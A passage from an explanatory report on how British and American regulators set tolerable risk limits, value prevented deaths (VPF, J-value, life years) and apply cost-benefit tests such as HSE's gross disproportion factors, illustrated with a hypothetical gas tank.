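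HSE also uses stricter figures for proposed houses near an existing chemical plant than for houses already there, because refusing permission costs much less than rebuilding a plant. In 2001 it advised against most sizeable housing developments where the yearly risk of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas was above 10 in a million, and did not object on safety grounds where the risk was below 1 in a million. A dangerous dose would kill susceptible people and injure or distress most others.

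The gas tank would catch fire once in 100,000 years, and any fire would expose people in the nearest houses to at least a dangerous dose. Their risk of such a dose is therefore 10 in a million per year, the level at which HSE starts to advise against building new houses there. The forty people who already live there have a risk of death twenty times below the limit for the public. Accepting the risk for existing houses but advising against new ones is consistent if tolerability depends on what it would cost to avoid the risk, as well as on the hazard.

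Many companies have adopted the figures for their own decisions. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses HSE's 2001 document widely, and, as the title indicates, they are critical of the results. HSE presents the document as an account of how its inspectors evaluate risks, and says it would not expect the average company to look at it. In 1992 HSE declined to say whether nuclear power was worth its risks, leaving that to Parliament and the public.

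### American goals for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also set its safety goals by comparison with other dangers, but as a percentage. In 1986 it said in a policy statement that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person living nearby already faced. A second goal applied the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Americans then had a yearly risk of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident and about 2 in 1,000 of dying from cancer, so the goals allowed added yearly risks of roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

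Both figures are lower than the British benchmark of 1 in 100,000, but the American goals concern an average person near the plant, while the British benchmark protects the most exposed individual. HSE estimated in 1992 that most people living near a modern British station would face a much lower risk than the benchmark, at or near 1 in a million, counting both normal operation and accidents.

A percentage limit tightens automatically as the rest of life becomes safer, but it also allows a country with dangerous roads to run more dangerous reactors. The Commission added a broader goal that the risks of nuclear power to society should be comparable to or lower than those of other practical ways to generate electricity. This is closer to the choice a government faces, because a country that rejects a reactor will usually build another kind of power station.

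### Many deaths in one accident

All these limits apply to the risk to an individual, so they don't account for how many people are exposed. HSE's example is a supermarket near a chemical plant. Each customer is there for perhaps an hour a week and runs a tiny risk, but the building is always full, so a major accident could kill many people. Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, the probability of single events that kill many people.

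They usually show it as an FN curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. The frequency at N = 100 includes accidents that kill 1,000 people, so the curve never rises from left to right. HSE put the worldwide frequency of chemical accidents that kill 100 or more people at about 0.25 a year, or one every four years. The curve for the gas tank is roughly a single step, which stays at 1 in 100,000 a year until about 20 deaths and then drops to almost nothing.

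A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph. In 2001, HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The illustrative AI limit from Buhl and colleagues, for events that kill at least 1,000 people, has the same form.

The British figure comes from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where refineries and chemical stores stood close to people's homes. HSE did a large study of the danger, and the operators made improvements. Afterwards the estimated chance of an accident that would kill or seriously injure more than 1,500 people was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. Basing the figure on that judgement follows Starr's method, but it uses the revealed preference of ministers and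 data from one place.

The Canvey judgement led to two different limits. HSE reported in 1992 that a government advisory committee on dangerous substances had converted the judgement into a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents with 500 deaths. By 2001 the limit was still 1 in 5,000 a year, but it applied to accidents with 50 or more deaths. If accidents with a tenth as many deaths may happen ten times as often, the committee's limit would allow 50 or more deaths once in 500 years, so the later limit is ten times as strict. HSE warned that its criterion might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

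A limit for each site also doesn't determine the total national risk. If fifty sites were each exactly at the limit, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about once a century. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it had moved to a limit for each plant, partly because ministers would decide on new stations one at a time and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. The advisory committee could not agree on a national limit for transporting dangerous substances either, and instead set a "scrutiny level" above which the risks would merit special study.

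### Whether 100 deaths at once are worse

To extend a limit from 50 deaths to other numbers, someone has to decide how much rarer the larger accidents should be. FN graphs use logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by ten, so the decision appears as the slope of a straight line. With a slope of −1, ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. With a slope of −2 they must be a hundred times as rare. Starting from the 2001 criterion, the limits would be:

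| Deaths in one accident | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

The advisory committee chose a slope of −1, which HSE explained makes no special allowance for aversion to large accidents. With that slope, the line through the 2001 criterion is F = 0.01/N. Under it, accidents that kill between 50 and 500 people may cause an average of about 0.023 deaths a year, and accidents that kill between 500 and 5,000 may cause another 0.023. Each tenfold increase in the size of the worst accident adds the same amount, so the line alone sets no limit on expected deaths. With a slope of −2, each tenfold range of accident sizes would add only a tenth as much as the range before it.

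The argument for treating all deaths equally is that each victim loses the same thing, whether they die alone or with others. Suppose a government can afford to prevent either one accident that would kill 100 people or 110 accidents that would each kill one. If it gives extra weight to large accidents, it may choose the first, and ten more people will die. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, asks more broadly whether officials overreact to improbable but conspicuous dangers such as nuclear power and neglect more ordinary ones.

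However, a disaster can do damage that a count of deaths leaves out. It may destroy a whole community or overwhelm the local hospitals. HSE pointed out that an accident approaching the size of Chernobyl would leave land and buildings unusable, and wanted in principle to measure "total detriment", a sum of all the harms. These harms are a good reason to take large accidents more seriously, but also to count the lost homes and land directly. An analyst who counts them directly and also uses a steeper slope to allow for them will count them twice.

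## How a prevented death is given a money value

Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average, it would prevent one death. If these people would pay an average of £20 each for it, their total of £2 million is the value of a prevented fatality (VPF). *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) uses this example to explain the British figure. American officials and most economists call the same quantity the value of a statistical life (VSL).

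The £2 million is a rate for trading money against small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. Someone who would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying would be very unlikely to accept £2 million in exchange for certain death.

### Deriving the rate

Economists derive this rate from expected utility theory, which assumes that people value a gamble by the satisfaction, or utility, that each outcome would bring, weighted by its probability. Let p be a person's chance of dying this year. Let u_alive be the utility of surviving with their present wealth, and u_dead the utility of dying and leaving that wealth to somebody else. Their expected utility is:

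(1 − p) × u_alive + p × u_dead

A measure that lowers p by a small amount r raises this total by r × (u_alive − u_dead). Paying £v for the measure lowers it by v × M, where M is the expected marginal utility of wealth. This is the utility of one more pound, averaged over surviving and dying:

M = (1 − p) × (utility of another pound if alive) + p × (utility of another pound if dead)

The most the person would pay is the amount at which the loss equals the gain:

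v / r = (u_alive − u_dead) / M

The left-hand side is pounds per unit of risk. Suppose someone rates survival 60 units of utility above death, and another £1,000 would give them 0.03 units. A pound is then worth 0.00003 units, and the rate is 60 / 0.00003, or £2 million. This person would pay £20 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

The numerator is larger when people expect the rest of their lives to be better, and smaller when they care a great deal about what they leave to their heirs. The denominator is smaller for rich people, because another pound matters less to them, so the rate rises with wealth. The rate also rises with p if people would rather have money while alive than leave it behind. This last effect is negligible for everyday risks, changing the rate by about 0.01% at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

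To value a policy, officials add up what everybody would pay for it. If each of n people gets a risk reduction of 1/n, the total equals the mean of the rates at which they would pay to reduce their own risk. Using the mean matters because a few people with very high rates can pull it far above the typical person's rate.

In the 1950s, British officials valued a road death mainly by the output the country lost, minus what the victim would have consumed. The economist Reynolds put the total cost of a death at £2,000 in 1952 prices and made no allowance for grief, which he thought economists were not competent to value. This method could give a pensioner's survival a negative value, so in 1967 another economist, Dawson, added £5,000 for pain, grief and suffering, enough to make everyone's value positive. Critics objected that people want safety because they don't want to die, and seldom think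 about national output. The transport department accepted this principle in the 1970s but only adopted a figure based on willingness to pay in 1988.

### Evidence from wages

Nobody can observe utilities, so economists look for situations in which people trade money for risk, usually in the labour market. If two jobs differ only in that one carries an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and pays £200 more a year, workers who take the riskier job are accepting £2 million per expected death. The US Department of Transportation bases its figure on choices people actually make, according to *Calculating the value of human life*, a University of Bristol policy report by the engineer Philip Thomas.

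Real jobs differ in many other ways, and the analyst has to separate the pay for danger from the pay for skill, experience or night shifts, as Otway and Cohen tried to do with Starr's miners. Workers also have to know the risks. If roofers underestimate the danger, they will ask for too little extra pay, and the estimate will be too low. A strong union in a dangerous industry can make it too high. Jones-Lee and Spackman add that wages give no information about people who have safe jobs or no paid job, and that a rate from building sites may not apply to roads.

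### Evidence from surveys

British officials chose to ask people directly, and a 1982 survey of a national sample produced 1,103 usable questionnaires. Drivers then had a yearly risk of death of about 10 in 100,000. In one question, interviewers asked respondents how much they would pay for a car safety feature that reduced this risk by 2 in 100,000, and how much for one that reduced it by 5 in 100,000.

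The smaller reduction gave a mean rate of £2.21 million and the larger one £1.21 million. Excluding those who would pay nothing, more than a third of the sample offered the same amount for both. Someone who would pay £50 for either reduction has a VPF of £2.5 million when asked about the smaller one and £1 million when asked about the larger. Economists call this scope insensitivity, and it means the researcher's choice of risk reduction partly determines the result.

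Taken at face value, the answers to a 1991 survey of non-fatal injuries implied that preventing six injuries with full recovery in a few months was worth more than preventing one death. Researchers also found embedding, where people offer as much for one item as for a bundle that includes it, and sequencing, where the answers depend on the order of the questions. In 1995 and 1996 they tried to remove these biases by holding discussion groups before and after the interviews, but this didn't work. They then asked about a stated number of prevented deaths instead of small probabilities, and scope insensitivity got slightly worse.

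The first British VPF based on willingness to pay depended partly on survey answers and partly on a judgement about how much weight to give traffic congestion. The median survey answers in 1982 pointed to a VPF of about £800,000, including some costs to the economy. Dalvi, a government economist, updated this to £890,000 in 1985 prices but recommended £500,000, mainly because the higher figure would favour safety over faster journeys when the department chose between road schemes. The department adopted his recommendation in 1988.

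### The survey of 167 people

The present British value goes back to a survey that Carthy and colleagues carried out in late 1997 and published in 1999. Members of the research team completed 167 interviews in Newcastle, York, Brighton and Bangor. To avoid asking anyone to put a price on a tiny probability, they split the task into two easier questions and linked the answers, so the method is called "chained".

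The first question was about an injury the researchers labelled X. The victim spends two weeks in hospital with slight to moderate pain, then recovers fully over 18 months. Respondents said how much they would pay for a certain and complete cure, and how much compensation would make up for suffering the injury with certainty. The mean answers were £5,258 for the cure and £33,746 for the compensation, and the medians were £3,000 and £10,000.

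The rate at which someone trades money for the risk of injury X should lie between those two amounts. Where it falls depends on how quickly the value of an extra pound declines as people get richer, so the researchers tried several mathematical forms for that decline. For someone who gave the two mean answers, the rate came to £10,516, about twice the first amount.

The second question linked the injury to death. Respondents had to imagine that a road accident would kill them unless they chose one of two treatments:

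- Treatment A had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them, and would otherwise leave them with injury X.
- Treatment B had a higher chance of killing them, p, but would otherwise restore them to normal health within three or four days.

Each card showed a different value of the risk p and a grid of 1,000 squares with that proportion blacked out. Respondents sorted the cards until they found the risk at which they could not choose between the treatments. The mean was 41 in 1,000 and the median was 12 in 1,000.

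Let a be the utility that someone loses through injury X, and d the utility they lose through death. Treatment A has an expected loss of 0.999a + 0.001d, and treatment B has one of p × d. If the two are equal,

d / a = 0.999 / (p − 0.001)

At p = 0.041, death is about 25 times as bad as the injury. Multiplying £10,516 by 24.975 gives £262,637 for someone who gave the average answer to every question.

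Averaging respondents' probabilities before calculating the value of a prevented fatality (VPF) gives a figure well below the mean of their individual VPFs. Suppose two respondents both value the risk of injury at £10,000, one with p = 0.011 and the other with p = 0.101. Their VPFs are £999,000 and £99,900, with a mean of about £549,000, but averaging the probabilities first gives only about £182,000. When the researchers calculated each person's VPF first, the mean was £2.98 million or £2.74 million, depending on the mathematical form, and the median was only £460,000 or £370,000, respectively.

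Much of that gap came from two people, whose answers implied VPFs of more than £235 million and more than £15 million. Without them, the means fell to £1.26 million and £1.03 million, less than half of what they had been. The researchers had already left out 16 people who would accept no extra risk of death to avoid the injury, because their answers implied an infinite value.

Two more mathematical forms gave trimmed means of £0.92 million and £1.55 million. After adding about £65,000 for medical costs and lost output, the researchers told the government that the means supported a VPF between £1 million and £1.6 million, while the medians supported a VPF of about £0.5 million. They concluded that any value from £0.75 million to £1.25 million would be consistent with the survey. The government chose the midpoint, £1 million, which was about 10% above the value it was already using.

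### The dispute over the chained method

The researchers checked their method by asking about a milder injury, W, with two or three days in hospital and full recovery within three to four months. They linked W to X, and then X to death. If people's answers were consistent, this longer chain should have produced about the same VPF as the shorter one, but its mean was about eight times as large. After they removed 15 extreme respondents, the mean was still 60–70% higher.

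Thomas and Geoffrey Vaughan argued in 2015 that these data showed the method was invalid and left the British VPF without a basis in evidence. Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, quote an earlier comment by Wolff and Orr that "if it were possible to validate the chained method, it would not be necessary". If people could reliably price a small risk of death, researchers could ask them directly and would not need the chained method. Because people can't, researchers have no reliable direct answers to test the method against.

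Another objection concerns wealth. Under one of the survey's mathematical forms, the logarithmic one, the two amounts that a person states for injury X determine how rich that person is:

wealth = (payment × compensation) / (compensation − payment)

With the mean answers, this gives about £6,200. Thomas's policy report calculates £1,730 or £5,252. The average British adult had £78,300 at the time, and the respondents were presumably not that much poorer. They may have been thinking of their spare cash, or disliked the idea of accepting money for an injury. In either case, the formula that turned their answers into a rate misdescribes the respondents, and the VPF depends on that rate.

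The researchers defended their work in *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality"'* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2015). The critics, Thomas and Vaughan, replied in the same journal volume with *'Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality"'* (2015). Two of the researchers, Jones-Lee and Loomes, then offered a second defence, and Thomas and Vaughan replied that the VPF was still unsubstantiated.

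Jones-Lee and Spackman had already made part of the case for the survey in 2013. They called the results of the check "far from ideal", but argued that each extra link adds its own errors, so the shorter chain, which produced the official figure, is more reliable. Their argument is a good reason to prefer the shorter chain but doesn't show that it is accurate, since both chains rely on the same kinds of question and the same assumptions about utility. Balmford and colleagues (2019) later found that chained questions gave more reliable values for adults than direct questions did. This is modest support, because direct questions had performed so badly.

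The critics are right that 167 interviews cannot support a precise national value. But the survey gave a range whose top was two-thirds higher than its bottom, and the government chose the single figure that British regulators use.

### The J-value

In 2006, Thomas and several colleagues proposed a replacement called the J-value, where J stands for judgement. It uses national statistics instead of surveys, and it measures the benefit of safety in extra life expectancy instead of deaths prevented. It is based on a life-quality index that rises with both income and remaining years of life. Paying for safety lengthens life but leaves less money to enjoy it, and the most it is reasonable to spend is the amount at which these two effects cancel out. J is the actual cost divided by that maximum, so a safety measure with a J above 1 costs too much.

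In a simplified version, life quality equals life expectancy multiplied by income to the power 0.2, which is 1 minus a risk-aversion value of 0.8. For example, a measure might add 0.01 years, or a little under four days, to the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left and an income of £30,000 a year. That is an increase of 0.025%. The person could lose five times that percentage of their income, or £37.50 a year, before they were worse off, which comes to £1,500 over 40 years. If the measure costs £750 per person, half that amount, J is 0.5 and the spending is justified.

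Thomas and Waddington call the method "fully objective", but its result depends heavily on the risk-aversion number. At 0.85, the same four days would justify spending £2,000, and at 0.9, £3,000. Thomas and Jones (2011), in *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"*, report values of 0.82 to 0.85 and defend them as within 20% of the government's central recommendation of 1.0. But at 1.0 the power becomes zero, so income no longer counts towards life quality, and this simple version sets no limit on spending.

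The supporting evidence is a graph of life expectancy against national income per head. Thomas's policy report says that the line predicted by the J-value accounts for 60% of the variation among 180 of 193 countries, and 80% among 162. It concludes that people trade income for longer life as the method assumes. That is possible, but a good fit does not show it, nor does it show how much Britain ought to spend on a safety valve. People in richer countries also have cleaner water, better hospitals and more schooling, and would live longer even if nobody made that trade.

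The J-value has an advantage when harm takes decades to appear, because it counts the years of life lost. A worker who receives a dose of radiation at 40 may die of cancer at 70, and Thomas and Jones point out that the VPF would treat this as if the accident had killed him at once. But the J-value's results can be uncomfortable. The authorities moved 335,000 people in two waves after Chernobyl, and the J-value implied that 80–90% of them should have stayed at home. Of the 116,000 people in the first wave, it supported moving the 31,000 who would otherwise have lost more than nine months of life expectancy. The other 85,000 would have lost three months on average.

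Jones-Lee and Chilton objected in 2017 that people may care about when their risk of death is reduced, as well as how much life expectancy they gain. In Britain, the chance of dying within a year is about 14 in 10,000 at age 40 and about 660 in 10,000 at age 80. For a 40-year-old, halving the risk at 80 adds about six times as much life expectancy as halving the risk now, even allowing for the chance of dying before 80, but they might still prefer to be safer now.

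Thomas and Waddington answered that the comparison was unfair, because the later reduction was about forty times larger and would cost far more to achieve. For reductions of equal size, the J-value would favour the earlier one. This describes the method correctly but only partly answers the objection, which was about how people value the benefit before anyone considers the cost. Two surveys have asked people to choose between earlier and later risk reductions that add the same life expectancy. Preferences divided roughly evenly, so many people care about timing but disagree about which they prefer.

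Emails with Thomas and Jones (2011) show that the Ministry of Defence asked the nuclear regulator for its opinion of the J-value, which the ministry was considering, and that the regulator commissioned an independent review to check its own work. HSE's economists accepted the technical content of that review, Spackman's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), and a group of officials from several departments reached similar opinions.

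The regulator's website summarised the review as finding the J-value "too simplistic to be a competitor to the methods now established". Niels Lind, a Canadian engineer who had helped to develop the life-quality index, complained. The emails in Lind (2011) show that the regulator at first refused to change the summary, then agreed to check whether it was fair to the review, and finally reworded it. The later wording, on the web page for Spackman's review, describes the J-value as "one of many ratios" for defining value for money, but the regulator did not change its position on the method itself.

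Thomas and Jones complained that the review left out eight J-value papers on radiation, although its purpose was to advise on nuclear safety. Their complaint had some merit, because the VPF is weakest for delayed deaths, which radiation can cause. Spackman had also worked with Jones-Lee on valuing safety, so he was not a neutral judge of a rival method. Lind made a more limited claim for the J-value than Thomas did. He compared it to a blood pressure meter, which gives useful information to a doctor, who still makes the decision.

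### The value of a life year

Britain has an official value for a year of life as well as for a prevented death. Suppose each of 1,000 people gains a thousandth of a year of life expectancy, or just under nine hours, and would pay £60 for it. Together they gain one year and would pay £60,000, which is the value of a life year. A related measure, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), adjusts for health, so two years at half of full health count as one.

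Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, reviewed these values for a group of government bodies led by HSE. At the time, Treasury guidance recommended £60,000 for each kind of year and £1.6 million, in 2010 prices, for a prevented fatality. Most British agencies derived their values for a life year and a prevented fatality from the 1997 survey. Chilton and colleagues found that published estimates of the value of a life year ranged from £216 to £230,113. They recommended a new national survey because no existing study was good enough to settle the figure.

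A single VPF is hard to reconcile with a single value for a year of life. Someone aged 40 has about 42 years left on average, and someone aged 80 about nine. If preventing either death is worth £2 million, each remaining year is worth about £48,000 for the younger person and £224,000 for the older one. Thomas regards this as illogical. But a fixed value per year would make preventing an older person's death worth much less, and surveys of willingness to pay cannot settle whether that is fair.

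Asking people directly about life expectancy also has a problem. Halving the risk of dying in a car over the coming year would add less than four hours to the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left. Many people would imagine those hours added to the end of a long illness and offer little or nothing for them. Chilton and colleagues therefore recommended another chained survey. Respondents would say what they would pay to cure an injury, and what risk of death they would accept for the same cure. If someone with 40 years left would pay £12,000 or accept a 1% risk of death, the injury is as bad to them as losing 0.4 years of life expectancy, so they value a year at £30,000.

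Two of the team, Chilton and Jones-Lee, had also worked on the 1997 survey. The researchers acknowledged that the method's main weakness is that linking one question to another can turn vague answers into extreme values. They reported that newer studies of QALYs had to exclude fewer than 10% of respondents as outliers, and asked for intensive pilot work before any national survey.

*Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (accepted by *Risk Analysis* in March 2026) develops this idea into a method for deriving the values of a statistical life, a life year and a QALY from the same people's preferences, with gains in life expectancy as the common unit. Departments could then keep their different measures without contradicting one another. The paper does not propose a new value. Thomas uses the same unit but infers what people want from national income, whereas this method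 would still rely on asking them.

### Official figures

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a current value of £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, a money estimate of the lost life. The other £570,000 is financial and covers lost output, health care, insurance, legal work and administration. Employers bear only £111,200, about 5% of the total, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend far too little on safety.

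| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, fatal injury at work | £2,264,000 (2025 prices) | Human plus financial cost |
| Department for Transport, road death, 2010 edition | £1,653,687 (2009 prices) | The 1997 survey, raised over time, plus economic costs |
| US Department of Transportation, 2015, in pounds | £7.01 million (range £3.94–9.78 million) | Choices people make |
| J-value for the average British person, 2015 | £8.6 million | Life expectancy and income |

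The transport department raises its value every year for inflation and growth in output per head, so the 2010 figure is now well out of date. The gap between its figure and HSE's partly reflects 16 years of rising prices. The £568,477 that the department's published breakdown lists for lost output includes the victim's own consumption, which the department moves from another column so that fatal and non-fatal injuries can be shown in the same table. Most of the total still comes from willingness to pay, so the breakdown doesn't mean that officials still value people by what they produce.

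In 1994 British Rail adopted two VPFs. It used the road figure of £715,330 for accidents over which people had some control, such as falls from a platform, and £2 million for risks that affected many people who had little or no control over them. Since 2003 Britain's railways have used the same VPF as its roads. RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* report that the industry's safety body revised the rail figure in 2025–26 and provides it to registered users.

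Surveys gave little support for the higher value. London Underground asked 222 people that year whether 25–30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed. When asked to choose between preventing the same number of deaths in large or small accidents, 46% chose small accidents and 23% chose large ones. These results support the decision by HSE's advisory committee to make no special allowance for large accidents. However, some respondents' answers partly reflected doubt that spending could prevent rare and unpredictable disasters.

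American values are much higher than British ones. Thomas's policy report puts the British VPF in 2016 at £1.83 million, about a quarter of the middle US figure for 2015. Higher American incomes explain only part of the gap, since the average American was much less than four times as rich as the average Briton. The rest probably comes from the methods. The American figure is based on observed choices, while the British one is based on a survey whose mean fell by more than half when the researchers removed two respondents.

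The second valve on the hypothetical gas tank would cost about £4.4 million per death prevented. In a simple cost-benefit comparison, it is too expensive at HSE's value for a prevented death but worth buying at the American value.

### The EPA's change of practice

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long used such values to justify limits on air pollution. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* puts the agency's figure at roughly $11.7 million per life. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two pollutants, ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). Reilly (2026) reported in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* that the change came with a final rule on emissions from turbines at power plants.

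The EPA's stated reason was that its past estimates were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said it would keep estimating emissions but would not put a value on their effects until it was confident enough in its models. ABC News (2026) quoted a post by the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, which said that the agency "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits". But Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* found no analysis of health benefits in the turbine rule.

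The change applies to two pollutants and does not abolish the VSL in American government. But Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the American system of valuing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that the affected air rules account for a dominant share of the deaths that recent EPA regulations would prevent. If the agency stops using such statistics, he said, "it will undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations".

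The EPA is right that the estimates are uncertain. Its calculation depends on both the number of deaths the pollution causes and the value of preventing each one, and the British surveys show how much that value alone can vary. But analysts usually deal with uncertainty by giving a range, and HSE tells users of its own figures to test whether a different value would change the result. The EPA still states the costs to companies in dollars. A comparison that includes those costs but no figure for the prevented deaths treats the value of preventing them as zero, which neither the wage studies nor the surveys support.

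## Testing whether a safety measure costs too much

At HSE's current value, the deaths that the gas tank's second valve would prevent are worth about £10,200, so a plain comparison with its £20,000 cost would let the owner leave it out. The British test is stricter. An operator may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, which HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses as a sum. The operator may refuse when

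cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is the multiple by which the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit before the owner may leave it out. A factor of 1 is a plain comparison of cost and benefit. The second valve costs 1.96 times its benefit, so the owner must fit it if the factor is 2 or more. The third valve costs 19.6 times its benefit, so the owner may leave it out even at a factor of 10.

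### What counts as a cost or a benefit

An operator can count the cost of installing and running the measure, training staff and doing extra maintenance. It can also count the business it loses by shutting the plant solely to do the work. It cannot count costs that fall on other people, or the price of a deluxe version when a simpler one would do.

When work on a safety measure stops an oil platform's production, the company's income is only delayed, because the oil is still in the ground when the work ends. The company may count the interest lost through the delay and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil. If lost production determines whether the measure costs too much, the company should also show that doing the work during a planned shutdown would not change the result.

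The benefits include every death, injury and illness that the measure would prevent among workers and the public. They can also include avoiding environmental damage, evacuations, decontamination and the use of the emergency services. If a measure aimed at fires also reduces exposure to fumes, both benefits count.

If the measure saves the operator money, for example by preventing damage to the plant, HSE normally subtracts the saving from the cost rather than adding it to the benefit. Suppose a measure costs £100,000, prevents expected casualties valued at £10,000 and saves £5,000 in expected repairs. Subtracting the repairs from the cost gives a cost-to-benefit ratio of 9.5, while adding them to the benefit gives 6.7. At a factor of 8, the operator could refuse the measure under the first calculation but not the second. HSE accepts adding the saving to the benefit when the equipment at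 risk itself protects people, such as a plant that treats hazardous waste, and acknowledges that this favours safety.

The operator has to justify its costs, its choice of factor and how cautious its estimates are. HSE's inspectors look for inflated costs and missing benefits. They do not require a company to consider how an accident would affect its reputation or share price, although these effects often strongly influence whether companies invest in safer technology.

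### An explosion that could kill 20 people

HSE illustrates the test with a chemical plant that has 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate that risk.

| Harm | People | Value per person (2003) | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
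| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Each line multiplies the number of people by the value, the yearly probability and the number of years. For the deaths, this is

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely even for an explosion this serious. It concludes that spending up to about £93,000 might be reasonably practicable, and that the company would have to justify using a smaller factor. The sum is modest for an accident that could kill 20 people because the explosion has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over the plant's life.

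At HSE's value of £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, the deaths line rises to £11,320. The other lines can't be updated in the same way because HSE now groups injuries by days off work. The gas tank with one valve has the same expected deaths over the same period, so eliminating its remaining risk of death would also be worth £11,320, before applying a factor.

The next table shows how much the company could have to spend to prevent the deaths alone, under different assumptions.

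| Assumption | Benefit | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 a year | £11,320 | £22,640 | £33,960 | £113,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | £113,200 | £226,400 | £339,600 | £1,132,000 |
| 1 in 1 million a year | £1,132 | £2,264 | £3,396 | £11,320 |
| 1 in 100,000, benefits discounted at 1.5% | £9,380 | £18,760 | £28,150 | £93,800 |
| 1 in 100,000, benefits discounted at 3.5% | £7,460 | £14,930 | £22,390 | £74,600 |

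A tenfold error in the probability matters as much as changing the factor from 1 to 10. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, now-withdrawn instructions for inspectors of hazardous installations, acknowledged that estimates of how often an accident happens may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

HSE therefore expects operators to vary their inputs and see whether the answer changes. According to the checklist, some inputs have ranges of threefold or more. If the ratio exceeds the factor by a smaller multiple than that, the result is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure unless the operator has already used the most cautious value. The third valve's ratio is 19.6, less than twice the factor of 10, so its owner would need to show that the estimates of leaks and valve failures were already pessimistic.

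### Discounting future deaths

Most safety measures cost money now and prevent harm over many years. Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive, because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and pay costs later. The Treasury discounts both at 3.5% a year. HSE discounts safety benefits at 1.5% because it reasons that people value safety more as they get richer. It assumed that income per head would grow by about 2% a year and that the value of a prevented death would grow at the same rate, so subtracting this growth from the 3.5% rate leaves about 1.5%.

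The difference between the two rates has little effect over a few years but a large one over several decades. At 3.5%, preventing a death 50 years from now counts for 18% as much as preventing one today, and at 1.5% it counts for 48%. HSE calls discounting over more than 50 years problematic and advises caution if a measure fails only because of discounting. The 1.5% rate also depends on a growth forecast. If income per head grew by only 1% a year, the same reasoning would give 2.5%.

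Discounting can make a safety measure harder to justify when the operator pays for it at the start. The £20,000 for the tank's second valve is due immediately, while its benefits arrive over 25 years. Discounting at 1.5% a year reduces those benefits from about £10,200 to £8,440, which raises the ratio of cost to benefit from 1.96 to 2.37. With a factor of 2, the owner may then refuse the valve, which would have been required without discounting.

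Discounting can have the opposite effect on a measure with running costs. Suppose the chemical company could eliminate the explosion by spending £1,000 a year on inspections. If it counts only the deaths, the ratio of costs to benefits is 2.2 without discounting. With costs discounted at 3.5% and benefits at 1.5%, the ratio falls to 1.8, so at a factor of 2 the company would have to pay for the inspections. HSE tells operators with large future costs to check whether discounting has this effect before they refuse a measure.

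### Where 2, 3 and 10 come from

The courts require a "gross" disproportion but have not said how large that is. HSE has no formula either and leaves inspectors to judge each case. Its nuclear inspectors took their rules of thumb from HSE's submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The submission suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

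The principle behind them is that the factor should rise with the danger, as Lord Justice Tucker suggested in *Edwards*. HSE's withdrawn instructions set it at 1 or possibly 2 for risks close to the broadly acceptable level and at least 10 at the limit of what is tolerable, and left everything between to professional judgement. The gas tank's residents have a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, much closer to the broadly acceptable level than to the limit, so a factor near 2 seems natural. At that factor, the owner must buy the valve at £20,000 but could refuse it at £20,500.

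Other organisations use different factors. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, recommends a factor of 10 unless a company already has its own. It also describes the Irish energy regulator's rule, which requires a factor of at least 2 and a robust justification for anything below 10.

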